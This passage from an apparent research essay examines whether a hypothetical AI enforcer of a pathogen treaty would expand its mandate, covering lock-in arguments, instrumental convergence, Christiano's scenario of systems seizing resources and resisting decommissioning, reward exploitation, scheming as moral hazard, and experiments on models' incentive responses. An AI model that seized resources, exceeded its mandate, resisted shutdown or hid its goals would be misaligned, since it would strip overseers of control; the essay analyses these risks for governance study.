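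Cartwright's conclusions are modest, and so is the fourth line. The list of supporting factors may also never be complete, because the historians who traced the human cases may have overlooked one that was always present. Every human inspectorate has had staff who could explain informally to a minister what else they might do. If such conversations mattered, an AI enforcer might lack a supporting factor that nobody recorded.

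### When the enforcer changes the system

California's reform reached schools with too few good teachers, and it also changed who was teaching, because the schools had to hire so many people at once. Steel calls this a structure-altering intervention, meaning one that changes the causal relationships on which the prediction depended. Even an accurate account of the system before such an intervention can fail to predict what happens afterward.

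Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, who described a government irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The water let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both rich and poor villagers were better off. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers, so poorer villagers lost wages. Landowners also had less reason to hold feasts, pay harvest bonuses and excuse tenants after a bad crop, which they had done to secure future workers. Someone who knew exactly how the village worked before the project could still have failed to predict any of these changes.

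Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. A statistical model may forecast the economy well while policy stays the same but fail when the government changes policy, because people then change how they make decisions.

An AI enforcer could alter the conditions of its own growth in the same way. Once it was searching every laboratory, states might close their own inspectorates to save money. A few years later it would be the only capable body, and the council would find it much harder to give a new task to anyone else. States might also depend on it so heavily that they would widen its mandate rather than risk a dispute that ended the treaty. The enforcer would have changed the shares in the transport formula, so figures collected before its deployment would be out of date.

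This objection applies at least as strongly to outcome extrapolation, since the record of past mandates includes no period in which states had handed their inspections over to an AI. Someone who reasons from causes can at least ask how each party would respond to the enforcer's arrival. For example, one might have foreseen the combine harvesters by asking what a landowner with two crops to bring in would do. The forecast will still be less reliable the further ahead it extends, so the states would do better to repeat it before each renewal than to rely on one made at the founding.

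### The same problem with language models

Trott's interest in Steel comes from research on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Cognitive scientists have discussed using them as "model organisms" for the human mind, much as toxicologists use rats. This means extrapolating from machines to humans, the reverse of the argument about mandates. Trott finds much less discussion of what such research would justify concluding about people, and suggests that working through particular cases with the extrapolator's circle in mind might expose problems that a general debate misses.

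One likely problem is that several mechanisms may produce the same pattern of results, a general point that Russo makes. If a language model and a group of students make the same mistakes on a reasoning test, the model may be reasoning as the students do, or it may have learned the pattern from text that people wrote. A researcher cannot tell which from the answers alone and would need evidence from some stage before the answer.

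Tests of the enforcer's fifth stage would face the same difficulty. An AI system that accepts every extra task in a simulation behaves like an official who wants a larger department, but it may only have learned to do whatever its users ask. The distinction matters for the forecast because an obedient system would stop when the council told it to, while one trying to expand its role might look for more work without being asked.

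## When some causes are missing and others are new

An official may want to run a larger department to advance their career. An AI enforcer would have no career, so its mandate might seem less likely to grow. The most detailed argument of this kind is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper is about whether institutions last rather than whether their mandates grow, but its argument has the same form: certain causes made past institutions behave as they did, AI could remove those causes, and so the past is a poor guide.

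### Why states have not lasted

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why governments have been unstable.

The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. If a single authority covered the whole world, there would be no foreign power to invade it.

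People also age and die, and their successors may want something different, but AI systems do not age.

New technologies and ways of living can favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would stop once every major technology existed. They might stop mattering earlier if one institution were so dominant that no rival could overtake it with a new invention.

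Lastly, governments fall to internal rebellion. A coup often depends on soldiers or police who join in or stand aside, and a government that relied on loyal AI systems would not need soldiers or police.

The argument can be set out in three lines:

1. Past institutions were unstable largely because of these four causes.
2. AI would make it possible to build an institution in which all four are weak or absent.
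3. So past instability is not strong evidence that such an institution would be unstable.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes the same point using a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it eventually settles in one slot, so a long period of change does not show that change will continue.

The third line gives a reason not to extrapolate from history, but it doesn't show that the institution would last. *AGI and Lock-in* supports that further claim with engineering measures. Error-correcting codes could preserve a record of the institution's goals, operators could often reset its AI systems to a tested state, and several systems with different experiences could vote on hard decisions. An argument about mandates also needs further support. If an AI enforcer has no ambition, a critic can't simply cite the record of ambitious officials,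 but the lack of ambition doesn't show that the enforcer would keep to its original task.

The second line depends on strong assumptions. Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that people have learned to give such systems the goals they intend. The longest-lasting kind of institution would also require most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. They claim that all this is feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely it is. They say that their four causes may overlap and are not a complete list. They are more confident that engineers could store a record of an AI system's goals than that the goals would stay the same, because they cannot identify and rule out every source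 of drift.

Holden Karnofsky had made a shorter case for lock-in, which he counted among the weakest points in his argument. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, he called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but nobody can yet test its main assumptions.

The treaty on engineered pathogens meets few of its conditions. The hundred states would keep their armies, so they could still attack the enforcer or withdraw from the treaty, and laboratory technology would go on changing. Of the four causes, only ageing would clearly disappear, and the treaty would replace it by ending the enforcer's authority after twenty years.

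### Keeping a goal while doing more

Even if the enforcer kept its goal for a thousand years, its activities could spread far beyond its original mandate. For example, if people could make DNA cheaply at home, the enforcer would learn much less from DNA suppliers' order books, and searching homes would serve its original goal better.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives more extreme examples of what an institution might do only to preserve its founders' values, such as watching the whole population, banning any AI better than its own, or stopping research that could raise questions the founders had never considered. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could probably manage with far less control. But each measure would expand its control even though its goal had not changed.

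Checks for changes in the goal could miss this. Suppose the operators reload the original enforcer and ask whether searching homes helps to prevent engineered pathogens. It may answer yes, and the newer system would pass. The check would work better if the founders had also stored a rule against entering homes, since the methods that preserve a goal could also preserve a limit. Finnveden and colleagues propose counting it as a sign of drift if the original system, given a fair summary of the newer one's plans, is confident that they break a rule it treats as absolute.

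The wording of the goal matters for another reason. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that a powerful agent will nearly always try to disable or disempower others if it is certain of an open-ended objective, one where more is always better. It also conjectures that an agent uncertain of its objective will not do this unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. If they are roughly right, "make an engineered pathogen as unlikely as possible" is a more dangerous instruction than "inspect these laboratories every month and shut down any equipment that someone is using to make one", because only the second has a point at which the enforcer has done enough, even though both are about a single weapon.

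### Causes missing from the list

A list of causes drawn from history may be incomplete or give some causes too much weight. *AGI and Lock-in* reports a disagreement about how much ageing matters. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible, because one concerns ideology and the other time in office. But Sandberg's result shows that removing a real cause can make little difference when other causes would soon have had the same effect.

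Overlooking a cause matters more the further ahead a forecast extends. Suppose a forecast overlooks a cause with a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down an institution in any given year. The chance of collapse from that cause is about 2% over twenty years and 63% over a thousand, and over ten thousand years the institution would almost certainly fall. Anyone who predicts stability for millions of years therefore has to rule out nearly every cause of collapse, however weak. A forecast for the treaty's first twenty years can still be reliable if it misses a few weak causes, but not if it misses a strong one.

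Some causes of mandate growth that are missing from the list might disappear with the human staff, while others might remain. Agencies may gain tasks because ministers like to announce a response to whatever is in the news, and ministers would still do this under an AI enforcer. Or doctors who inspect laboratories for pathogens may also notice dangerous working conditions, feel a professional duty to act, and gradually become safety inspectors. An AI enforcer might not feel that duty, in which case this kind of growth would stop.

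### Losing the brakes

A counteracting cause is something that slows or stops mandate growth, such as a budget limit or a hostile legislature. Human staff can be one too. An inspector may refuse to search the laboratory of a minister's political opponent, tell a journalist about the order, or resign. The four sources of instability in *AGI and Lock-in* could all have restrained human institutions in this way:

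| Source of instability | How AI could remove it | How it could have limited a growing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | One authority covers the world, or no rival can match it | Outsiders resist the institution or offer people somewhere else to go |
| Ageing and death | AI systems do not age | New officials drop their predecessors' projects |
| Technological and social change | The institution is too dominant for an invention to threaten it | Its methods become obsolete and rivals take over its work |
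| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers, police and clerks | Staff refuse, leak or resign |

The last column is our inference, since Finnveden and colleagues studied whether institutions survive. They regard reliance on human supporters as a weakness that AI could eliminate, but the same reliance is a safeguard against mission creep.

The cost of labour is another constraint. A government that used human agents to watch everyone constantly would need about one for every person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, hardware with at least roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. They expect AI to become so cheap and plentiful that constant surveillance of each person would take only a small fraction of the world's productive capacity.

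The treaty's designers can replace some of these brakes. A fixed allowance would limit an AI as well as it limits a human agency, but an allowance set only in money would weaken as computing gets cheaper. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that the price of computation has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed sum of money would buy 36 times as much computing after twenty years. The pathogen treaty avoids this by capping both money and computing power. The brake provided by staff who refuse orders is harder to replace, because an AI that sometimes disobeyed its principals would worry them for other reasons.

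External restraints on the enforcer, such as a divided council, would mostly remain. Whether AI makes growth less likely therefore depends largely on whether the human staff had done more to cause growth or to restrain it.

### A reason to gather resources

An AI enforcer might also have a reason to expand that does not depend on a career. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and gathering resources. Its best-known advocates are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. An AI whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not fetch coffee afterwards. By the same reasoning, an enforcer's conduct might look like ambition or fear of closure because it could find more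 illegal pathogens with more computing power and prevent more of them if it kept running after its authority lapsed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the claim into three, from weakest to strongest: power would help many agents reach their goals, many agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

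Thorstad mainly examines the strongest claim and finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Mission creep requires much less, since an enforcer that borrowed the computers of a laboratory it was inspecting would exceed its mandate without threatening humanity. His point about having several goals is more relevant to mission creep, because an enforcer that also cared about staying within its instructions might leave those computers alone.

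Thorstad doubts that advanced AI would pursue a badly worded goal blindly. Some simple systems have exploited badly chosen rewards. For example, one agent, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. But he argues that systems with broad training understand instructions better. He told a language model that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the mistake in conversation, but it is weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do over months of work with real equipment.

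Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. In a one-off choice between two acts, rationality alone doesn't, because random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, but he does find three weaker biases.

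If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to favour acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take prize A now or wait and choose from nine others. If all ten are equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she prefers one of the later prizes and waits. Gallow stresses that this isn't the same as wanting to survive. Sia might play Russian roulette because each round she survives leads to another choice, while the safe option ends the game.

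The third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and choose between A and B, or change them so that she will choose A. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

This bias could work against mandate growth. An enforcer that wanted to keep its goal might resist a council that tried to add chemical weapons to its task, as well as one that tried to end its work on pathogens. The bias would make authorised growth harder and make the enforcer more likely to defy its principals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is only about which choice is more likely, so both could be right.

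Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original thesis. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals will be at least as likely to choose it as the other. But many positions can't be ranked this way.

His proof uses a choice that we can illustrate with four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead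 of 1/3. Which option gives the agent more power depends on what it wants, so instrumental convergence does not predict which one it will choose.

The exception is absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let an agent bring about almost anything. Tarsney argues that most agents of the kind he models would find this tempting unless they could already expect to do very well without it or seeking it had very large downsides. The thesis may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where grabbing power is risky. The pathogen treaty looks more like this case, since it involves a hundred states with their own armies. The artificial superintelligence in the night-watchman proposal would be closer to having absolute power.

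Gallow and Tarsney both use random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. The enforcer's goals would not be random, because developers would choose its training, but those goals might not be exactly what the developers intended. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This would matter if extra computers improved the enforcer's chances only slightly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument from self-preservation to dangerous resistance to shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions, including some about how an agent balances conflicting goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that nation-states seek power without destroying every competitor, and that AI systems might also want only a limited amount of power.

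Instrumental convergence therefore gives us a possible new cause of growth but no estimate of its strength. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats it as a conditional claim to test on particular models, and a forecast should do the same. The risk is greatest for an enforcer with an open-ended goal and a realistic chance of overpowering its principals.

### Why the old result might return

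Outcome extrapolation is most convincing when many causes lead to the same result. Suppose ten independent causes each have a 15% chance of making a mandate grow. Together they give about an 80% chance that it does. If an AI enforcer lacked three of them, the chance would still be about 68%. Someone who relied on the record alone, without knowing any of the causes, would be off by only 12 percentage points. A critic who concluded from the three missing causes that the mandate wouldn't grow would be much further off.

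Selection could also bring back the old result, even if the original causes were gone and nobody inside the institutions wanted growth. It requires institutions that differ from one another, conditions in which some kinds last longer than others, and successors that resemble the ones that lasted.

Imagine 100 AI enforcers, 20 with wide mandates and 80 with narrow ones. Every ten years, governments renew 90% of the wide mandates and 60% of the narrow ones. After five rounds, about 12 wide and 6 narrow mandates remain. The share of enforcers with wide mandates has risen from a fifth to about two-thirds, although no mandate has grown. Such selection would help predict what most surviving enforcers will look like, but not what will happen to any one enforcer's mandate.

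A single enforcer's job could grow through selection if the principals kept replacing the system that did it. For example, an enforcer trained to deal only with pathogens might refuse the council's request to police chemical plants. The council could then commission a more accommodating system. If the council replaced every system that refused, it would eventually have one that accepted new work, so refusals would only delay the job's growth.

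Finnveden and colleagues partly answer arguments from selection. They say competition between values matters mainly when the competitors start on fairly equal terms, so a dominant institution could ignore it. Dominance may protect an enforcer from rival enforcers, but not from a council that can replace it.

The historical evidence for selection is also mixed. International organisations with several broad functions have tended to outlive narrow ones, but American agencies that adapted proactively were more likely to be closed. So we can't assume that selection favours institutions that grow.

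### Combining causes with a base rate

A simple model with invented figures shows how much these points could change a forecast. In the model, staff ambition has a 0.4 chance of producing mission creep in a human institution within twenty years, the availability of a capable body has a 0.3 chance, and a crisis has a 0.3 chance. Unlisted causes have a combined chance of 0.1.

Mission creep fails to happen only if every cause fails to produce it. If the causes are independent, we can multiply their chances of failing and subtract the result from 1:

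1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.74

The transport formula also gave 74% for human institutions, but only by coincidence. For an AI enforcer without staff ambition, we leave out the 0.6:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.56

Removing ambition, which has a 40% chance of producing growth, lowers the 74% overall probability of growth by only 18 percentage points. The drop is smaller than 40 points because in many of the cases where ambition produced growth, another cause would have produced it anyway.

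Human staff may also counteract growth by refusing or obstructing improper tasks. If their resistance halved the growth of human institutions, from 74% to 37%, and an AI enforcer faced no such resistance, the AI's figure would stay at 56%, making it the riskier of the two despite its lack of ambition. Even if resistance prevented only a quarter of the growth in human institutions, their figure would be 55%, slightly below the AI's.

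Instrumental convergence can enter the model as a new cause. The table gives it a 0.2 chance of producing growth:

| Assumptions | Human institution | AI enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| No brakes and no new cause | 74% | 56% |
| A brake halves growth in both | 37% | 28% |
| The brake works only on the human institution | 37% | 56% |
| No brakes, but the AI has a new cause | 74% | 65% |
| The brake works only on the human institution, and the AI has a new cause | 37% | 65% |

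The AI lacks the same cause in the last three rows as in the first two, so we can't infer from that absence alone which kind of enforcer is safer, or by how much.

A base rate can improve the weakest figure in the model, the 0.1 for unlisted causes. The three listed causes alone would produce growth in 71% of human institutions. If historians find that 80 of 100 comparable bodies grew, and there was no brake, unlisted causes must have had about a 0.32 chance of producing growth, not 0.1. The estimate for an AI enforcer without ambition then rises from 56% to 67%, provided all the unlisted causes would also affect the AI. If they all depended on human staff, the estimate would be 51%.

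If the historians had found growth in only 60 of the 100 bodies, the listed causes would predict more growth than occurred. Either the estimates for those causes are too high or a brake was at work. Historians could not tell from the record how strong the brake was, because unlisted causes might have offset some of its effect. For example, the rate for human institutions would be 60% if there were no unlisted causes and the brake prevented 15% of growth, but also if unlisted causes had a 0.32 chance of producing growth and the brake prevented 25%. For an AI enforcer with no ambition and no brake, the first combination gives a 51% chance of growth and the second gives 67%. To choose between them, historians would have to look for cases in which officials stopped an expansion, which are easy to miss because nothing grew.

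The calculations so far also assume that the causes are independent. If they instead overlap as much as possible, a capable body and a crisis produce growth in the same 30% of institutions, and ambition alone would have expanded all of these. With unlisted causes still independent, the chance that a human institution's mandate grows is then 46%, and removing ambition lowers it only to 37%. At the other extreme, the three listed causes never coincide. Their chances add up to 100%, so every human mandate would grow, and removing ambition would lower the figure to 64%. Removing ambition could therefore reduce the risk by as little as 9 percentage points or as much as 36.

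One cause may also depend on another. Governments may notice that an agency could take on a new task only when its ambitious officials point this out. An AI enforcer without ambition would then lose two causes at once, leaving only crises and the unlisted causes, and its figure would fall from 56% to 37%. Historians could investigate this by using the archives of human agencies to find out who first suggested each new task.

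## A test case: does the economics of delegation apply to AI?

In 2019 Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether economists' research on delegation already tells us how badly AI agents could serve the people who use them. Hanson started from what economists had found about agents in general. His critics asked which conditions had produced those findings and whether those conditions would hold for AI. The dispute is relevant to an AI enforcer, although it was not about mandates, because an enforcer is an agent with a delegated task. If it expanded its own mandate, economists would count much of that expansion as a cost of delegation.

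### What an agent gains

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the principal-agent problem to AI. According to the paper, this problem can arise whenever a principal delegates a task to an agent and cannot learn everything about the agent's characteristics and actions. If the two want different things, the agent can use what the principal doesn't know. Economists call this moral hazard when the agent's actions are hidden, as with an employee who slacks when nobody is watching. They call it adverse selection when the agent's qualities are hidden, as with a seller who conceals a used car's faults.

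Agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the pay needed to hire it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use the example of a gold mine. A digger who works hard has a 2/3 chance of finding $2,000 of gold and otherwise finds $500. Slacking lowers the chance of the larger find to 1/3. Hard work costs the digger the equivalent of $10 in effort, and the owner can see the gold but not the effort. Suppose also that the digger cares only about the average gain and has no other job available.

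A fixed wage gives the digger no reason to work hard. If the owner instead pays a bonus b for the big find and nothing otherwise, hard work is at least as good for the digger as slacking when

(2/3)b − 10 ≥ (1/3)b

The bonus must therefore be at least $30. (Rauba and colleagues put it at $100, which is more than is needed on their own figures.) The digger then earns $20 on average for work that costs $10, so the rent is $10. If the owner can also impose fines, the rent disappears. A $20 reward for the big find and a $10 fine for the small one give the digger the same incentive to work, but the average pay is only $10.

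| Arrangement | Does the digger work hard? | Digger's average gain after effort | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can see the effort and pays $10 for it | Yes | $0 | $1,490 |
| Hidden effort, no bonus | No | $0 | $1,000 |
| Hidden effort, $30 bonus | Yes | $10 | $1,480 |
| Hidden effort, $20 reward and $10 fine | Yes | $0 | $1,490 |

Once the owner offers the right bonus, not being able to see the effort costs only $10 out of $1,490.

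An AI enforcer would draw no wage, but Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, suggest that computing power could replace the wage in the models. The rent would then be extra computing power that the system can use for its own purposes. Under the weapons-ban treaty, the council might grant the enforcer computing power for inspecting laboratories, and the enforcer might use it for something else.

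### Christiano's forecast and Hanson's objection

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong. The first is a slow catastrophe, in which machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, even where this differs from what they want. An automated police force might reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security. In the second, training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats do, and this could end in sudden breakdowns. One of Christiano's examples is a law enforcement system that abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself against people who want to decommission it, which is close to the worst case for an AI enforcer.

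Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that Christiano's forecast did not fit the research on delegation. He thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to benefits, so that people who get twice as much done through agents also lose about twice as much to them. He read the forecast as requiring losses to grow so much faster than benefits that people ended up far worse off than before, and he knew of no support for this in the literature.

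Hanson also listed factors that make delegation harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other. He did not list high intelligence. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the losses in their models are still typically "limited and modest". He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, for example, would do better with more capable ones.

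Hanson used both kinds of inference. His list of factors is about causes, but his main argument extrapolated from outcomes: losses had been modest across a large literature, so they would probably be modest again. He noted that a search for "principal-agent" returned 234,000 papers. Much of that literature describes models rather than actual events, and a result that recurs in many models is not a base rate, because economists choose which situations to model.

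Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his forecast did not depend on unusually high rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and eventually have more influence than people. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict, but leaves them with a smaller share of the world's influence. Carlier and Davidson accepted this answer, though they thought Hanson's reading of the original essay was reasonable. They pointed out that if an employee buys a gun with his earnings and later shoots his employer, the harm is enormous but is not agency rent.

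So Christiano could be right about the future even if the economists are right about the size of rents. An enforcer might divert only a little computing each year, and the council could measure that amount accurately without learning what the enforcer would do with the computing it had accumulated over twenty years.

### Actions that the principal has not thought of

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, in which a very capable AI pursues a simple goal by a method that its designers never imagined. The great majority of the models in the research on delegation don't apply directly to this scenario, even though the harm comes from the delegated task itself, because in them the principal knows every action that the agent could take.

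In the gold mine, the owner cannot see how hard the digger works but knows that working and slacking are the only options. Suppose the digger can also dig out the pillars that hold up the roof, which contain gold. This guarantees the big find for the same $10 of effort, but the mine collapses a year later. With the $30 bonus, the digger gains $20 by removing the pillars and only $10 on average by honest work, so he removes them. An owner who had never thought of this loses the whole mine, while the digger's rent rises by only $10.

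The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that a model of this kind is easy to write down. He suggested that economists may have given it little attention because its conclusion follows immediately. He also warned against reading the literature as proof that such outcomes cannot happen.

Garrett shows that the models don't address this danger, but not that the danger is real. Before calculating anything, an economist has to assume either that people would overlook a catastrophic action or that they wouldn't. Carlier and Davidson cite the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks simple terms in an AI's objective would easily prevent harmful actions. If he is right, the usual models may be adequate, but we can't use them to find out whether he is right.

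Hanson objected that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do. If this unawareness explained much of what goes wrong in practice, economists would have had good reason to add it to their models. This is a fair argument about human agents, and it suggests that unawareness seldom ruins the people who employ them. The argument is weaker for an AI that can find actions no person has thought of, because economists were not trying to explain such an agent. One of Hanson's critics conceded that so large a departure from ordinary experience counted somewhat against the scenario, but thought a sudden, large gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to it.

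### Agents that nobody can punish

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, takes up Hanson's example of a child monarch and mentions some real ones. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the main administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study settings in which institutions punish agents who go too far, whereas a king's advisers could sometimes get away with anything.

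Armstrong points out a gap in the models, names a condition on which the modest losses depend, and gives cases in which that condition failed and the principal lost everything. These cases don't show how common such failures were, because lists of deposed rulers leave out those whose regents served them loyally. A commenter on Armstrong's post said the relevant evidence would be whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult rulers. If they did not, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may matter less than the cases suggest.

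In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) explain why institutions matter even when nobody intends to betray anyone. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People can't write one, partly because they can't think of everything and partly because courts can't check everything. Their incomplete contracts still work fairly well because law and custom supply the missing terms. A human inspector told to search a laboratory would understand that this doesn't include reading the staff's personal letters. An AI enforcer might not, unless its developers had found a way to give it the same background understanding.

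Neither argument shows that enforcement would fail for AI. Carlier and Davidson thought it plausible that people could enforce agreements with AI systems if those systems were about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AIs helped. They added that people who could not enforce agreements with AIs would promptly realise this and stop using them. That seems too confident, since a state that had closed its own inspectorate might realise it and still be unable to stop using the AI. The weapons-ban enforcer would itself be the powerful AI that enforces the rules, so someone else would have to hold it to its mandate. A hundred states with armies might manage to do that, though perhaps not with the night-watchman superintelligence.

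### Agents that are cleverer than their principals

In the usual models, the principal is fully rational and well informed, so it delegates only when it expects to gain. The mine's owner can always pay nothing and collect $1,000 on average, so he would never knowingly choose a contract that brought in less. The losses are therefore modest partly because of how economists set up the problem.

Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They searched extensively, asked several contract theorists, and found two papers. Hanson maintained that such models existed and did not produce huge rents. When a reader asked for examples, he suggested three papers, but the reader reported that none of them had an agent more rational than its principal.

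Economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, but that would also be true if nobody had looked. Models that assume every agent is perfectly rational cannot be used to compare smarter agents with less smart ones. This gap leaves Hanson without evidence that a very capable AI would be a safe agent, and his critics without evidence that it would be dangerous.

The research identifies some causes that might differ for AI. Carlier and Davidson cite work showing that rents rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and that competition between agents reduces them. A more capable AI might do work that people find harder to check, which would raise its rents. But AI systems are also easy to copy, so a principal could choose among many competitors, which would lower rents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe results showing that strong rewards for a task that is easy to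 measure can damage an agent's performance on another that is hard to measure, which supports the first half of Christiano's forecast.

Hanson's own list is less reassuring when we apply it to the weapons-ban enforcer. The council could not easily see what the enforcer was doing in thousands of laboratories. It would have only one enforcer, so it could not threaten to hire a rival. If it commissioned several copies of the same system, they might coordinate more easily than human officials could. These are reasons to expect larger losses than usual, even if the enforcer is no more intelligent than the council.

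### Can the same objection be made to any theory?

Carlier and Davidson's broadest criticism is that the models are brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can change the results. They quote a textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says economists have reached very few general results about the best contracts. To get a definite answer, an economist has to specify the situation in more detail, and the answer may not apply elsewhere.

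Hanson replied that thousands of critics had already rejected economic theory by arguing that its conclusions depend on unproven assumptions. One could say the same about any theory in any field, so if the objection worked, nobody could use theory.

He is right about the general objection. Every model leaves something out, so pointing this out doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect a different result. But some of his critics' replies were more specific. In the gold mine, allowing fines reduces the rent from $10 to nothing, which hardly affects the owner. If we add an action that the owner doesn't know about, the owner can lose the mine. If a critic shows that a particular assumption keeps the losses small, and gives a reason to think it would fail for AI, that objection doesn't apply equally to every theory.

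Brittleness also limits what the critics can claim. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the size of AI agency rents would depend on the task and many other details, so there is no general answer. This rules out confident forecasts of either disaster or modest losses.

### Later work on AI agents

Several later papers apply the framework to existing AI systems, though few test it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the economics and law of agency to describe problems such as hidden information and divided loyalty, and argues that the conventional remedies have limits when the agent is an AI. The framework may therefore help describe the problems with AI agents even if its solutions do not work for them.

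Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should treat systems of several AI agents *as* principal-agent problems. In such a system, a supervising agent divides up a job and other agents do the parts. The supervisor can't see everything the other agents have seen, because each has its own instructions and working memory. If their goals also conflict with the supervisor's, Rauba and colleagues say, both conditions for a principal-agent problem are present. They classify AI scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that the principal does not share, as moral hazard when the agent is already acting against its principal, and as adverse selection when it hides its goals until it has gained trust.

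The paper assumes that the framework fits, without running any experiments to test it, and takes its evidence of conflicting goals from other researchers. It also assumes that AI agents maximise some measure of their own benefit, on the grounds that developers train them to optimise an objective. But rewarding a system for certain results during training does not necessarily make it pursue those rewards when it is in use. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be.

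In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested a prediction of the theory. A language model could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger to another agent. Discovering the danger made the team succeed, which was worth 1, and the model received a share of that value. With a fee of 0.10, a model that maximized only its own score should help when its share was above 45%, because it had to give up the 0.35 reward and pay the 0.10 fee. Each model made 3,015 decisions with different fees and shares.

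For three of the five models, the share at which they switched to helping was close to the prediction, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. A fourth model, Fable 5, chose to help in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own score. It correctly identified the higher-scoring option every time, so it had not misunderstood the payoffs. Even Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three that switched near the predicted point, helped in 46.3% of such decisions.

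In a fuller version of the game, where the partner was also a language model, Fable 5 behaved very differently. It paid the fee in only 5.6% of cases when the fee was 0.15, although both agents would have scored more if both had paid and used what they learned. So the theory predicted some models well in one setting, but a forecaster could not have assumed that it would fit a given model or that a model would behave the same way in both settings. The models were also told the payoffs, so the results show how they respond to incentives they are given, not whether they have aims of their own.

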